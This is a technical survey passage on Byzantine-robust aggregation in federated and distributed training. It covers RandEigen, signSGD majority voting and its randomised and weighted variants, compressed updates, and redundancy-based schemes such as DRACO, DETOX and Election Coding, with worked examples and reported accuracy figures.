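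The server first shortens every update by replacing its d parameters with a much smaller set of numbers, each a random mixture of all d. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, with high probability, this changes the distances between updates only slightly. The number of mixtures grows with the logarithm of d. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a million parameters become about 1,400 numbers, and a billion become about 2,100.

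The server then uses power iteration to estimate the direction in which the shortened updates vary most. It starts with a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the table of variances, which is now small. Each multiplication stretches every component of the direction in proportion to the variance along it. In the example with 100 parameters, each multiplication stretches the attackers' component ten times as much as any other, so after three multiplications it has grown 1,000 times as much.

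The second change removes the preset threshold, which the server could set only if it already knew the variance of the honest updates. An attacker therefore no longer has a fixed threshold to stay below. RandEigen stops when the largest variance changes by less than one part in 100,000 between passes, after 2f passes, or once it has removed 5f updates, whichever comes first. The server then averages the original, full-length versions of the remaining updates. The CAF filter in CafCor, a later system that adds noise for privacy, also works without knowing the honest variance.

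RandEigen's computation grows in proportion to nd, ignoring logarithmic factors. The clients do no extra work, but the server reads every update, as with Krum.

Lee and colleagues proved that when fewer than one in twelve clients are Byzantine, RandEigen's expected error stays within a constant multiple of the honest updates' largest standard deviation, and the constant does not depend on d. But the constant, √20 × (2n/f + 2), is large. It is about 116 when one in twelve clients is Byzantine and about 900 when one in a hundred is.

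The bound also depends on the variance among the participating clients, which can be high when there are few of them. With 100 clients and a million independent parameters, each with variance 1, each honest update lies about 1,000 from the mean. Along the direction of any one update, the variance among the clients is about 1,000²/100 = 10,000 instead of 1. The evidence that RandEigen protects real networks therefore comes mainly from experiments.

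### How RandEigen performed

The main tests used 100 clients and image networks with about 262,000 parameters. Lee and colleagues also used 20 clients to train BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, to classify sentences as positive or negative. The table gives the accuracy in percent when a fifth of the clients used HiDRA and, for comparison, the accuracy of averaging without an attack.

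| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 94.5 | 81.1 | 94.5 |
| Plain average | 10.0 | 8.8 | 44.8 |
| Older filter, in blocks | 9.8 | 10.1 | 43.7 |
| RandEigen | 93.4 | 76.8 | 92.7 |

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen against nine distinct attacks, though they report ten because they count HiDRA once for images and once for text. RandEigen withstood all of them, but the older filters did about as well against most attacks other than HiDRA. In one backdoor attack on BERT, the attackers' trigger worked every time under plain averaging, 9.1 percent of the time under an older filter and 6.6 percent of the time under RandEigen. When nobody attacked, RandEigen reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

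RandEigen's clearer advantage in these cases is speed. On the image networks it took 2 to 3 seconds per round, while the older filters, using blocks of 1,000 parameters, took 32 to 42 seconds, about 15 times as long. Larger blocks would weaken HiDRA, but they sharply slow the older filters, and with blocks above 8,000 parameters RandEigen was more than 300 times faster. Plain averaging took less than a hundredth of a second, so even RandEigen requires over 200 times as much server computation as no defence.

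The proof covers Byzantine fractions below 8.3 percent, but these tests used much higher ones. RandEigen worked at 20 percent and gave similar results up to 33 percent. One of its safeguards has no effect at 20 percent, because it limits removals to five times the number of Byzantine clients, which is then the total number of clients. Above 33 percent, either accuracy dropped sharply or backdoors worked as well as they did without a defence. Lee and colleagues also warn that filtering cannot stop an attack that succeeds without moving the average much in any round.

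### The price when nobody attacks

RandEigen loses up to 2 points of accuracy when all clients are honest, which is small compared with what other rules can lose. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, and that it rises with the number of Byzantine clients a rule can tolerate.

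The earlier example shows why. Given the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, a rule that tolerates one Byzantine client must output 0. If all five clients are honest, the true mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16, so the squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance. In general, if a rule tolerates f̂ Byzantine clients out of n, its worst-case squared error when all clients are honest is at least f̂/(n − f̂) times the variance. The trimmed mean's worst-case error equals this lower bound.

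The loss carries over to training because the rule keeps discarding the same unusual clients. In tests by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with very heterogeneous data and no attackers, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell from about 89 to 10 percent as f̂ rose from 0 to 7. Mixing each update with its nearest neighbours first restored accuracy to as much as 86 percent, but only when the tolerance for Byzantine clients was low.

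Plain averaging can be the better choice when the attack is weak. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* considers clients that train on wrong labels but otherwise follow the rules. If the clients' data differ enough, averaging has a smaller error than the leading robust rules, and no rule can reduce that error by more than a constant factor.

### Guessing the number of Byzantine clients

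Krum, the trimmed mean and RandEigen all require the server to choose f̂, a guess at the number of Byzantine clients, without knowing the true number f. If the guess is too low, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and two Byzantine clients send 1,000. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 removes the 0.9 and only one of the 1,000s, so the average of the rest is about 201.

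Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the cost of guessing too high. If f̂ is at least f, no rule that tolerates f̂ Byzantine clients can have a robustness coefficient below

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

The table gives this lower bound for 100 clients. If ten clients are Byzantine and the guessed number is lower, the trimmed mean's error has no upper limit.

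| Guess f̂ | No Byzantine clients | Ten Byzantine clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 5 | 0.05 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

With ten Byzantine clients, raising the server's guess of their number, f̂, from 10 to 20 more than doubles the floor on the error, and guessing 49 raises it almost tenfold. The error of Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing is within a factor of 84 of the floor, so the formula shows how the error grows but not how large it is. The median needs no guess, but with 100 clients it equals a trimmed mean with f̂ = 49, so the server always gets the highest floor.

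Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. When the honest clients had similar data, correctly guessing that four clients were malicious gave 75.8 percent accuracy. Guessing seven lowered accuracy only slightly, to 74.0 percent, but guessing three lowered it to 25.7 percent.

Overestimating the number of Byzantine clients reduced accuracy more when the data were very heterogeneous. Accuracy fell from 54.6 percent with a guess of four to 43.7 percent with a guess of seven. With no Byzantine clients at all, it fell from 65.6 percent with plain averaging to 43.4 percent with a guess of seven. A server that expects some attackers should therefore guess high when the clients' data are alike, but when the data differ, it has no option that loses as little accuracy.

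*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (November 2026) still listed adapting to an unknown Byzantine fraction as an open problem. It also found that dividing a fixed amount of data among more clients can make robustness harder, because each client has fewer examples and its update is noisier.

### When the clients change every round

A server that knows the total number of Byzantine clients may still not know how many take part in a given round, because federated learning usually samples clients. A small sample can contain an unusually high share of attackers.

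Suppose 30 of 200 clients are Byzantine, or 15 percent, and the server picks ten at random. Krum's condition n ≥ 2f + 3 then allows three Byzantine clients in the round. The probability of picking exactly i of them is

C(30, i) · C(170, 10 − i) / C(200, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For i = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 18.9, 35.2, 28.4 and 13.0 percent. The remaining 4.5 percent is the probability of picking four or more, which breaks Krum's condition. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 99 percent. In about 0.8 percent of rounds, at least half of the sampled clients are Byzantine, and no rule can give a guarantee.

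*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to study networks with unreliable connections, such as satellite links. It also assumes 200 clients, 15 percent of them Byzantine, and an aggregation rule that tolerates up to a third. When each client had a 2 percent chance of taking part, a typical round had only about four clients, and the Byzantine share exceeded the limit in over 21 percent of rounds. Such a round harms the model only if the attackers also send damaging updates. In a simulation using the median, the squared error of the model's parameters stayed near 0.01 with 3 percent participation but fell below 0.001 with 30 percent.

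Attackers who can choose when to take part are more dangerous. If the Byzantine clients in this example took part three times as often as the honest ones, their average share of a round would rise from 15 percent to about 35 percent.

The server can guard against rounds with many Byzantine clients by choosing a larger f̂, but this raises the floor on κ sharply when few clients take part. With ten clients, f̂ can be at most 4. In the worked example, a round most often has one Byzantine client. Setting f̂ = 4 in such a round gives a floor of 4/(10 − 1 − 4) = 0.8, compared with 0.125 for f̂ = 1.

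Sampling more clients per round is a better remedy. With 40 clients instead of ten, the standard deviation of the Byzantine share falls from about 11 percentage points to 5. When too few clients are available at once, the server can skip the round, but this slows training. Maric and Abbas instead had the server store updates until it had at least eight. In their simulation, this prevented the late jumps in error, and early training was about as fast as without protection.

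## SignSGD: one vote per client on each parameter

Sampling more clients per round makes a Byzantine majority less likely, but every extra client must upload an update. SignSGD with majority vote shrinks that upload to one bit per parameter. Each client reports only whether each entry of its gradient is positive or negative, and the server uses the majority sign for each entry. The later system DRACO also uses majority votes, but on whole results instead of single parameters.

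### One round of voting

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, describe the following procedure:

1. Each client computes a gradient on a batch of its own examples. It may also average in its earlier gradients, as in client momentum.
2. It sends the server the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
3. The server adds up the signs for each parameter and returns the sign of the total.
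4. Every client moves each parameter by a fixed step η, in the direction opposite to the returned sign. The suggested default for η is 0.0001.

With the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10, all five clients vote +1. The server receives only signs, so the liar gains nothing from the size of its update. The most harm it can do is to vote −1, which lowers the total from 5 to 3 and leaves the majority at +1.

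A Byzantine client therefore has the same influence on a parameter as an honest one. It can change the outcome only when the other votes are almost tied, and then it reverses one step of size η. Even if attackers win every vote in a round, that round moves a network with 1.66 million parameters a distance of only about 0.13.

But the server no longer receives the magnitudes of the gradients. If every client's gradient is 0.001, the variance across clients is zero, yet the vote returns 1. No finite robustness coefficient κ can bound the vote's error in terms of the variance, so signSGD's guarantees instead concern how often the vote gets the sign right.

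Each number in an ordinary update takes 32 bits and a sign takes one, so sending signs cuts the upload 32-fold, from 6.7 megabytes to about 0.2 for the same network. The server's reply shrinks by the same factor, but only for clients that take part in every round. A client that has missed more than 32 rounds can download less data by fetching the whole model than by fetching the vote results from every round it missed. The server does about as much work as in plain averaging, one addition per client and parameter.

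Signs also reveal less than numbers. In the earlier one-neuron example, the gradient revealed two pixel values, whereas the signs of its three entries are all −1. The server still sees how each client voted on every parameter. TierSecAgg, a later system, prevents this by counting votes without revealing the tally.

### The first tests and a proof for blind attackers

In 2018, Bernstein and colleagues used majority voting to train ResNet-50, an image network, on the ImageNet photographs. They rented 7 to 15 machines from Amazon, each with one graphics processor. Making 80 passes through the data took about 25 percent less time with voting than with ordinary averaging, but accuracy on the test images was slightly lower. Voting cut the data sent by a factor of 32, but communication was often only four times faster, including the time to pack the signs into bits. The machines had connections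 of up to 10 gigabits per second, so the test is weak evidence of how voting would perform on phones.

The network still learned when three of seven machines sent the opposite of their true signs, although training needed a smaller step size to be stable. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, also with seven machines, Multi-Krum broke down completely when there were more than two attackers, which is its limit for seven clients. Accuracy under voting fell more gradually.

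An earlier paper, *signSGD* (2018), had proved that without attackers, a vote among many clients works at least as well as one client alone. Bernstein and colleagues extended the proof only to "blind" attackers. A blind attacker computes an honest gradient and multiplies each entry by a number it chose before seeing the gradient. Only the sign of that number matters, and a negative number does the most harm.

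Suppose an honest client gets the sign of a parameter's true gradient right with probability p. A blind attacker who inverts its vote is right with probability 1 − p, because it sometimes inverts a mistake. The expected number of correct votes is then

(n − f)p + f(1 − p) = n/2 + (n − 2f)(p − 1/2)

This exceeds n/2 whenever fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine and p is above 1/2. The vote therefore tolerates any share of blind attackers below one half, however noisy the gradients are. But Bernstein and colleagues note in an appendix that attackers who cooperate could control the vote, and the proof does not cover this case.

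The proof also depends on p being above 1/2. Bernstein and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the noise in each gradient entry has a single peak and is symmetric. To show what can happen without this assumption, they use a gradient that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, but its sign is negative 90% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, since about 90 of 100 clients would vote the wrong way.

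### Attackers who know the true gradient

*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who collude, know the true gradient and see every honest vote. These attackers can still send only signs, so they do the most harm by voting against the true sign on every parameter.

The attackers now contribute no correct votes at all. The n − f honest clients contribute (n − f)p on average, and the vote comes out right on average if this is more than n/2. Dividing by n and rearranging gives the condition

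f/n < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest clients are always right, p is 1 and the limit is one half, as for blind attackers. Any noise lowers it.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and p is 0.8. The expected number of correct votes is 80 × 0.8 = 64. If the honest clients' errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(80 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 3.6, so 64 is almost four standard deviations above a 50-vote tie. The correct sign fails to win a majority on about one parameter in 4,500.

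If p is 0.6, the expected number of correct votes falls to 48, and a correct majority forms only about 28 percent of the time. If the same 20 attackers were blind, the expected number would be 56, and the honest clients would still win on average.

### Why tolerance shrinks during training

The probability p depends on how large the true gradient is compared with the noise in a client's estimate of it. As the true gradient shrinks during training, honest votes become little better than random guesses. The table assumes normally distributed noise.

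| True gradient divided by the noise's standard deviation | Probability p that an honest vote is right | Limit on the Byzantine fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 0.95 | 47.4% |
| 0.84 | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 16.7% |
| 0.13 | 0.55 | 9.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.51 | 2.0% |

With 20 percent of the clients Byzantine, the attackers start to win the vote once the gradient falls below about 0.32 standard deviations of the noise. They then push the parameter away from its best value until the gradient is large enough for the honest clients to win again, so the parameter hovers around this point instead of settling.

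Real networks reach this stage early. When Bernstein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 examples, every gradient entry was below 1.15 standard deviations of the noise by about the 40th pass through the data. If that noise is normally distributed, no parameter can tolerate more than about 43 percent Byzantine clients, and parameters with smaller gradients tolerate fewer.

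Larger batches help because they reduce the noise, whose standard deviation halves when the batch size quadruples. Mengoli and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 27 clients. The attackers did not know the true gradient, so they estimated it by a vote among themselves and all sent the opposite. With batches of 64, training failed once more than 33 percent of the clients were Byzantine. When 13 of the 27 clients (48 percent) were Byzantine, training failed with batches of 256 but succeeded with batches of 512. The researchers ran each setting only once. A batch of 512 is almost a quarter of the roughly 2,200 images each client held, and many phones have fewer than 512 examples in total.

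*Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single client can use momentum instead of large batches and need about as many examples in total. The result concerns noise, not attackers, but we can use the threshold to estimate how much momentum could help against them. With β = 0.9, momentum cuts the noise to about 0.23 times its former level. If the true gradient barely changes over those rounds, p rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, which raises the limit on attackers from 16.7 to about 42 percent. But the MNIST clients used momentum with β = 0.9 and still needed large batches against the biggest groups of attackers.

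Mengoli and colleagues also state how fast training converges, but their theorem and its proof disagree. Writing a for f/n, both contain a factor that grows without limit as a approaches the threshold. In the theorem it is

√((1 − a)p) / ((1 − a)p − 1/2)

whereas the proof ends with

√(1 − a) · (p − 1/2) / ((1 − a)p − 1/2)

At a = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the first is 5.7 and the second is 1.9. The last step of the proof also makes the probability of a failed vote four times smaller than the paper's own lemma allows. The theorem treats p as fixed, although p falls towards 1/2 as the gradient vanishes. These problems make the stated rate unreliable, but they don't affect the threshold, which follows from counting votes.

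### When the honest majority is wrong

So far every honest client has been estimating the same gradient. If their data differ, the vote can fail even without an attacker. Suppose three honest clients have gradients of +1, +1 and −10 for some parameter. The average is about −2.7, so gradient descent should raise the parameter, but the vote is two to one for a positive sign, which lowers it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* that when the number of clients is odd and the median isn't zero, the majority sign for a parameter is the sign of the clients' median gradient. SignSGD therefore moves towards a point where the median gradient is zero, while the goal of training is a point where the mean gradient is zero.

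They illustrate this with a model that has one parameter, x, and three clients whose errors are (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. The average error is lowest at x = 4.33. If x starts near zero, the vote raises it until it reaches 2. Above 2, two of the three clients vote to lower it, so x stays near 2 however long training runs, even though the average gradient there is still about −2.3.

Here, p is an average over clients who may be consistently wrong about the true sign. In the example with +1, +1 and −10, only one honest vote in three is right. Since this is below the threshold of one half, adding more clients of the same kinds makes the wrong outcome more certain. Larger batches and momentum don't help either, because the votes are wrong even without noise.

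### Randomised signs

A client can convey the size of its gradient by sometimes voting against its own sign. In the method that Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, propose, a client with gradient g votes +1 with probability

(b + g) / (2b)

and −1 otherwise, where b is at least as large as the largest gradient of any client. A client's vote then averages g/b, so the expected total is proportional to the sum of the gradients. The upload is still one bit per parameter.

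With b = 10, each client whose gradient is +1 votes plus with probability 0.55, and the client with −10 always votes minus. The outcome is wrong only if both +1 clients vote plus, which happens with probability 0.55², or about 30 percent, so the vote is right about 70 percent of the time. With 30 clients in the same proportions, it is right about 94 percent of the time.

The method tolerates fewer than |Σg|/b liars, where Σg is the sum of the honest gradients. For the three clients this limit is 8/10, so a single liar voting +1 turns the expected total from −0.8 into +0.2. With 30 such clients the limit is 8, so seven liars don't change the sign of the expected total. This is the same threshold as before, with p averaged over the honest clients. If b is fixed, the threshold shrinks during training because the gradients get smaller.

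Jin and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 31 honest clients, each holding images of only some of the ten digits. To these they added Byzantine clients, which voted against the true average gradient. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Byzantine clients | Plain vote, two digits each | Randomised, two digits each | Plain vote, four digits each | Randomised, four digits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
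| 0 | 70.0 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 92.3 |

When each client had only two digits in its data, the plain vote did worse with no attackers than the randomised vote did with four attackers. But these runs set b for each parameter to the largest gradient of any client, which nobody knows in practice. Setting b too high makes the vote less robust, since doubling b halves the number of attackers it can tolerate.

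Randomising the sign this way is equivalent to adding a random number between −b and b to the gradient and then taking the sign. Chen and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy in 2019 and proved that noise brings the expected median closer to the mean. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/b, where b is now the standard deviation of the noise, but each round's result varies more as b grows. With normally distributed noise, the votes can also satisfy differential privacy, as the noisy updates in CafCor do.

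### Weighted votes

The server can also learn which clients to trust. In *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (Park and Lee, 2024), the server compares each client's votes with the outcomes of past rounds and estimates the fraction q on which the client was wrong. It then multiplies the client's vote by a weight of

ln((1 − q)/q)

A client that is wrong 20 percent of the time gets a weight of about 1.39, and one that is wrong half of the time gets zero. A client that is wrong 80 percent of the time gets about −1.39, so the server reverses its vote. Because of this reversal, a client that always inverts its honest vote is as useful as an honest client.

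Park and Lee tested this with 15 clients on image data. When fewer than half of the clients always inverted their signs, accuracy was almost the same as without an attack. With nine such attackers, training failed because the server judged its clients against wrong outcomes. Flipping each sign with probability one half did more harm than always flipping it, since random votes contain no information. But the model could still learn with 12 of the 15 clients voting at random, because random votes cancel on average.

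These results assume that the same clients attack throughout and flip signs at a constant rate. An attacker who knows the rule could vote honestly until it has a high weight and then start to lie. A client with an estimated error rate of 10 percent has a weight of 2.2, which is more than the combined weight of five clients with error rates of 40 percent. Weighting therefore removes the equal votes that limited a liar's influence.

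Jin and colleagues also combined randomised signs with weights based on reputation. Their server starts building reputations early in training, when gradients are large and the vote is usually right. With these weights, training on CIFAR-10 with five attackers almost matched the accuracy of an attack-free run, whereas it diverged without them.

Weights can also correct for unequal computing power. In *SignSGD with Federated Voting*, Park, Poor and Lee (2024) consider honest clients with different batch sizes. The plain vote can fail to converge in this setting, so they give more weight to clients with large batches, whose signs are more often right.

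All of these schemes need a record of how each client voted in earlier rounds, so they are hard to combine with hidden votes or with clients that rarely return. They can also penalise clients with unusual data. In the example with +1, +1 and −10, the third client always disagrees with the outcome. If the server weights it by its record on that parameter, the weight turns negative and the client's correct vote counts for the wrong side.

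### Sending a few exact numbers instead of every sign

Instead of sending signs, a client can shrink its update by sending exact values for a small random selection of parameters, which allows the server to apply a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. However, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* that simply combining this compression with a robust rule is not enough.

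Selecting entries at random makes honest clients' updates differ even when their gradients are the same. Suppose two clients have the gradient (1, 2, 3, 4), and each sends one of its four entries. The server multiplies what it receives by four so that the result is right on average. If one client sends its second entry and the other its fourth, the server gets (0, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 16). A Byzantine client can hide easily among honest updates that differ this much. When clients send a tenth of their entries, the added variance is nine times the squared length of the gradient.

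Gupta and colleagues propose a method, RoSDHB, with two remedies. The server picks the same entries for every client, so the two clients in the example would both produce (0, 8, 0, 0). It also keeps a running average of what each client has sent, which fills in the missing entries over many rounds, and applies the robust rule to these averages.

Gupta and colleagues tested RoSDHB with ten honest clients, using the trimmed mean against the attacks from *Fall of Empires* and *A Little Is Enough*. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack, when clients sent at most a tenth of their entries, RoSDHB reached over 92.5 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with about 88.5 percent for the best earlier method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On CIFAR-10, where clients sent at least a quarter of their entries, it reached over 70 percent, compared with about 44 percent. The gap was also wide on MNIST when the clients' data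 were very heterogeneous, at 93.7 percent compared with 71.9 percent.

RoSDHB's guarantee holds only if the differences between honest clients' gradients stay within a limit, and the final error it allows grows with those differences. The error bound has the same form as for a robust rule without compression, but the number of rounds needed to reach it grows in proportion to the compression.

Sending a tenth of the entries takes 3.2 bits per parameter, about three times as many as a sign vote. The server also has to store a running average for every client. For 100 clients and 1.66 million parameters, it needs about 1.3 gigabytes of memory in total. These averages are useful only if the same clients return round after round. Gupta and colleagues leave clients that take several local steps per round, as in FedAvg, to future work.

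## DRACO: repeating the work and taking the majority answer

Honest clients can disagree in a sign vote because each computes its gradient on different data. If several machines do the same calculation on the same data, the honest ones return identical answers, and any answer that differs from theirs must be wrong. Engineers have long used this to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, by giving one task to several machines and keeping the majority answer. John von Neumann applied majority votes to noisy logic circuits in 1956.

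*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to training machine-learning models. It uses workers instead of clients. Workers have no data of their own and compute on the examples the server assigns them.

### Groups that compute the same sum

Suppose up to f of the n workers are Byzantine. In the simpler version of DRACO, the repetition code, a round has four steps:

1. The server divides the workers into groups of r = 2f + 1 and splits the round's examples equally among the groups.
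2. Every worker in a group computes the gradients for all of the group's examples and sends their sum.
3. For each group, the server keeps the vector that most of the workers sent.
4. The server adds up these vectors and updates the model.

With 15 workers and 150 examples per round, each worker would normally compute 10 gradients. To tolerate two Byzantine workers, r must be 5, so there are three groups of five. Each worker computes gradients for all 50 of its group's examples, five times as many as before. If both Byzantine workers are in the same group, the server receives three identical honest vectors and two false ones from that group, and it keeps the honest vector because it is in the majority. The sum of the three groups' majority vectors is exactly the sum of the 150 honest gradients.

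Each worker still uploads only one vector. The server can find the majority by reading a group's vectors once while keeping one candidate and a counter. A vector that matches the candidate raises the counter, and a different one lowers it. When the counter is zero, the next vector becomes the candidate. If more than half of the vectors are identical, the final candidate is the majority vector. The server's work therefore grows with nd, whereas Krum's grows with n²d.

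### Why 2f + 1 copies are necessary

If only f workers compute a gradient, all of them may be Byzantine and return the same wrong value. With between f + 1 and 2f copies, the server may detect a disagreement but cannot always tell which value is correct, because at least half of the group may be Byzantine.

Chen and colleagues proved that this limit of one half holds however the messages are encoded, so every example must go to at least 2f + 1 workers.

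The extra work per worker depends on the number of Byzantine workers, not on their share. Tolerating ten takes 21 times the work per worker, whether there are 50 workers or 5,000. A cluster of n workers that tolerates f Byzantine ones computes gradients n/(2f + 1) times as fast as one machine. With seven Byzantine workers among 15, all the workers form one group and each processes the whole batch, so the cluster is no faster than a single honest machine. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, the cluster is less than 5 times as fast as one machine, however many workers it has.

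### Exact recovery and the cyclic code

Robust averages such as the median keep the error within a multiple of the variance among honest updates. In DRACO, the honest vectors within a group are identical, so both this variance and the error are zero. The final model is the same as one trained without attackers, and any proof that ordinary training converges still applies. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* fails because it relies on differences among honest updates, and there are none within a group. No examples are lost either, since the honest workers in a group process the same examples that were assigned to the Byzantine workers.

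The repetition code requires the group size to divide the number of workers, but DRACO's second version, the cyclic code, has no such requirement. It arranges n parts of the batch in a circle, and each worker takes 2f + 1 consecutive parts, starting from a different place. No two workers have the same set of parts, so the server cannot look for matching messages. Each worker sends a weighted sum of its gradients, with weights chosen so that honest messages satisfy 2f known equations. False messages break these equations in a pattern that shows which workers sent them, much as an error-correcting code locates damaged symbols. The server drops those messages and combines the rest into the exact sum.

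To save time, the server identifies the Byzantine workers from one random combination of all the parameters, which has zero probability of missing a false upload. Workers combine their gradients using complex weights, which would double the upload size, but a worker can avoid this by packing two parameters into each complex number.

### Running times against the geometric median

Chen and colleagues compared DRACO with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. They ran 45 workers on machines rented from Amazon and made one, three or five of them Byzantine, picking new ones at random in each round. The attackers sent either their true gradient multiplied by −100 or a vector with −100 in every entry.

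On CIFAR-10 with reversed gradients, the repetition code was 2.6 to 5.5 times as fast as the geometric median at reaching accuracies of 80 to 88 percent. The geometric median never reached 90 percent. On a small network that classifies film reviews, the code was up to 19 times as fast. The table shows the average seconds per round for ResNet-152, a larger image network, with five Byzantine workers sending the constant vector.

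| Method | Workers' gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |

With the repetition code, the workers took almost 13 times as long to compute gradients as with plain averaging, but the whole round took only 2.3 times as long because most of the time went to communication. DRACO was faster than the geometric median only because the server needed 212 seconds to compute that median. A robust rule that takes less time to compute could be faster than DRACO, though it would not recover the exact gradient.

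### DETOX: small groups followed by a robust rule

DRACO needs 11 copies of every gradient to tolerate five Byzantine workers. In *DETOX*, Rajput, Wang and colleagues (2019) used only three copies and accepted that some majority votes would give a false result. The server divides the workers into groups at random, takes a majority vote in each group, and then applies a robust rule such as Multi-Krum or the median to the winning vectors.

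With 45 workers in 15 groups of three, a false vector can win only in a group with at least two Byzantine members. If five workers are Byzantine, a random division produces 0.43 such groups on average, and about 60 percent of divisions produce none. On average, about 3 percent of the inputs to the robust rule are then false, instead of 11 percent. This depends on the attackers not knowing the groups in advance. If they could choose which machines to corrupt after the division, they could control two groups with four machines.

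Rajput and colleagues tested this set-up against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. On CIFAR-10, DETOX raised the accuracy of Multi-Krum from 45.2 to 80.3 percent and that of the median from 43.7 to 86.2 percent. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median's accuracy from 8.6 to 59.5 percent. Voting explains only part of this gain. Each winning vector also averages over 96 examples, compared with 32 for a single worker without DETOX, so honest inputs vary less and malicious ones are harder to disguise.

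DETOX also saved time because the robust rule had fewer vectors to process. Under a simpler attack that reversed gradients, the median with DETOX reached 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about five times as fast as the median alone.

The proof that only a few groups fail requires groups of at least 3 + 2 log₂ f workers, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. That is about 7.6 for five Byzantine workers, so the proof doesn't cover the tests with groups of three. The required size grows slowly, reaching about 16 for 100 Byzantine workers, compared with 201 in DRACO.

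### Election Coding: repeated work for sign votes

In *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (2019), Sohn, Han and colleagues added redundancy to signSGD. Each worker computes the gradient signs for several parts of the data, takes the majority sign for each parameter, and sends only those majority signs. The server then takes a majority vote among the workers.

Consider an example with five parts of the data and five workers, one of them Byzantine. If each worker handles one part and the true signs split three to two, the Byzantine worker can reverse the outcome. In the exact version of Election Coding, worker A handles part 1, worker B handles parts 2 to 4, and workers C, D and E handle all five. C, D and E always find the true majority. A and B cannot both get it wrong, because at least three of the five parts would then have the minority sign. At least four workers therefore find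 the right answer, so even if one of them is Byzantine and lies about it, at least three of the five votes are still correct.

Each worker in this example handles 3.8 parts on average, more than the three that DRACO needs to tolerate one Byzantine worker, but each worker uploads only one bit per parameter. Another version requires less computation because it assigns fewer parts to workers, at random, but it does not guarantee a correct result. With nine workers, three of them sending inverted signs, and two parts per worker on average, this version reached 88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 609 minutes. The plain sign vote took 750 minutes to reach 79 percent and never reached 88.

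Sohn and colleagues reduced the work further by taking half as many examples from each part, which makes each sign noisier. With 15 workers, each handled three half-size parts on average, so the effective redundancy was 1.5, and with five workers it was 1.25. Accuracy was still 20 to 30 percentage points higher than with the plain vote.

The proof for the random version holds only if each worker does far more computation. In the paper's example, 20 percent of the workers are Byzantine and the chance of a wrong sign stays below 1 percent once there are at least 40 workers. By the paper's formula, each of 40 workers would have to handle about 24 of the 40 parts.

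### Cheaper successors

The server can nearly halve the number of copies by computing a few gradients itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) uses f + 1 copies, so every group contains at least one honest worker. If all members of a group agree, their answer must be right. If two disagree, the server asks for their sums over half of the examples, then over half of those, until it finds one example on which they differ. It then computes that example's gradient itself, which exposes at least one liar. With 15 workers and f = 2, each worker does three times the normal work instead of five, and the server computes at most two gradients per round. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) extends this approach from sums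 of gradients to any task that splits into independent parts.

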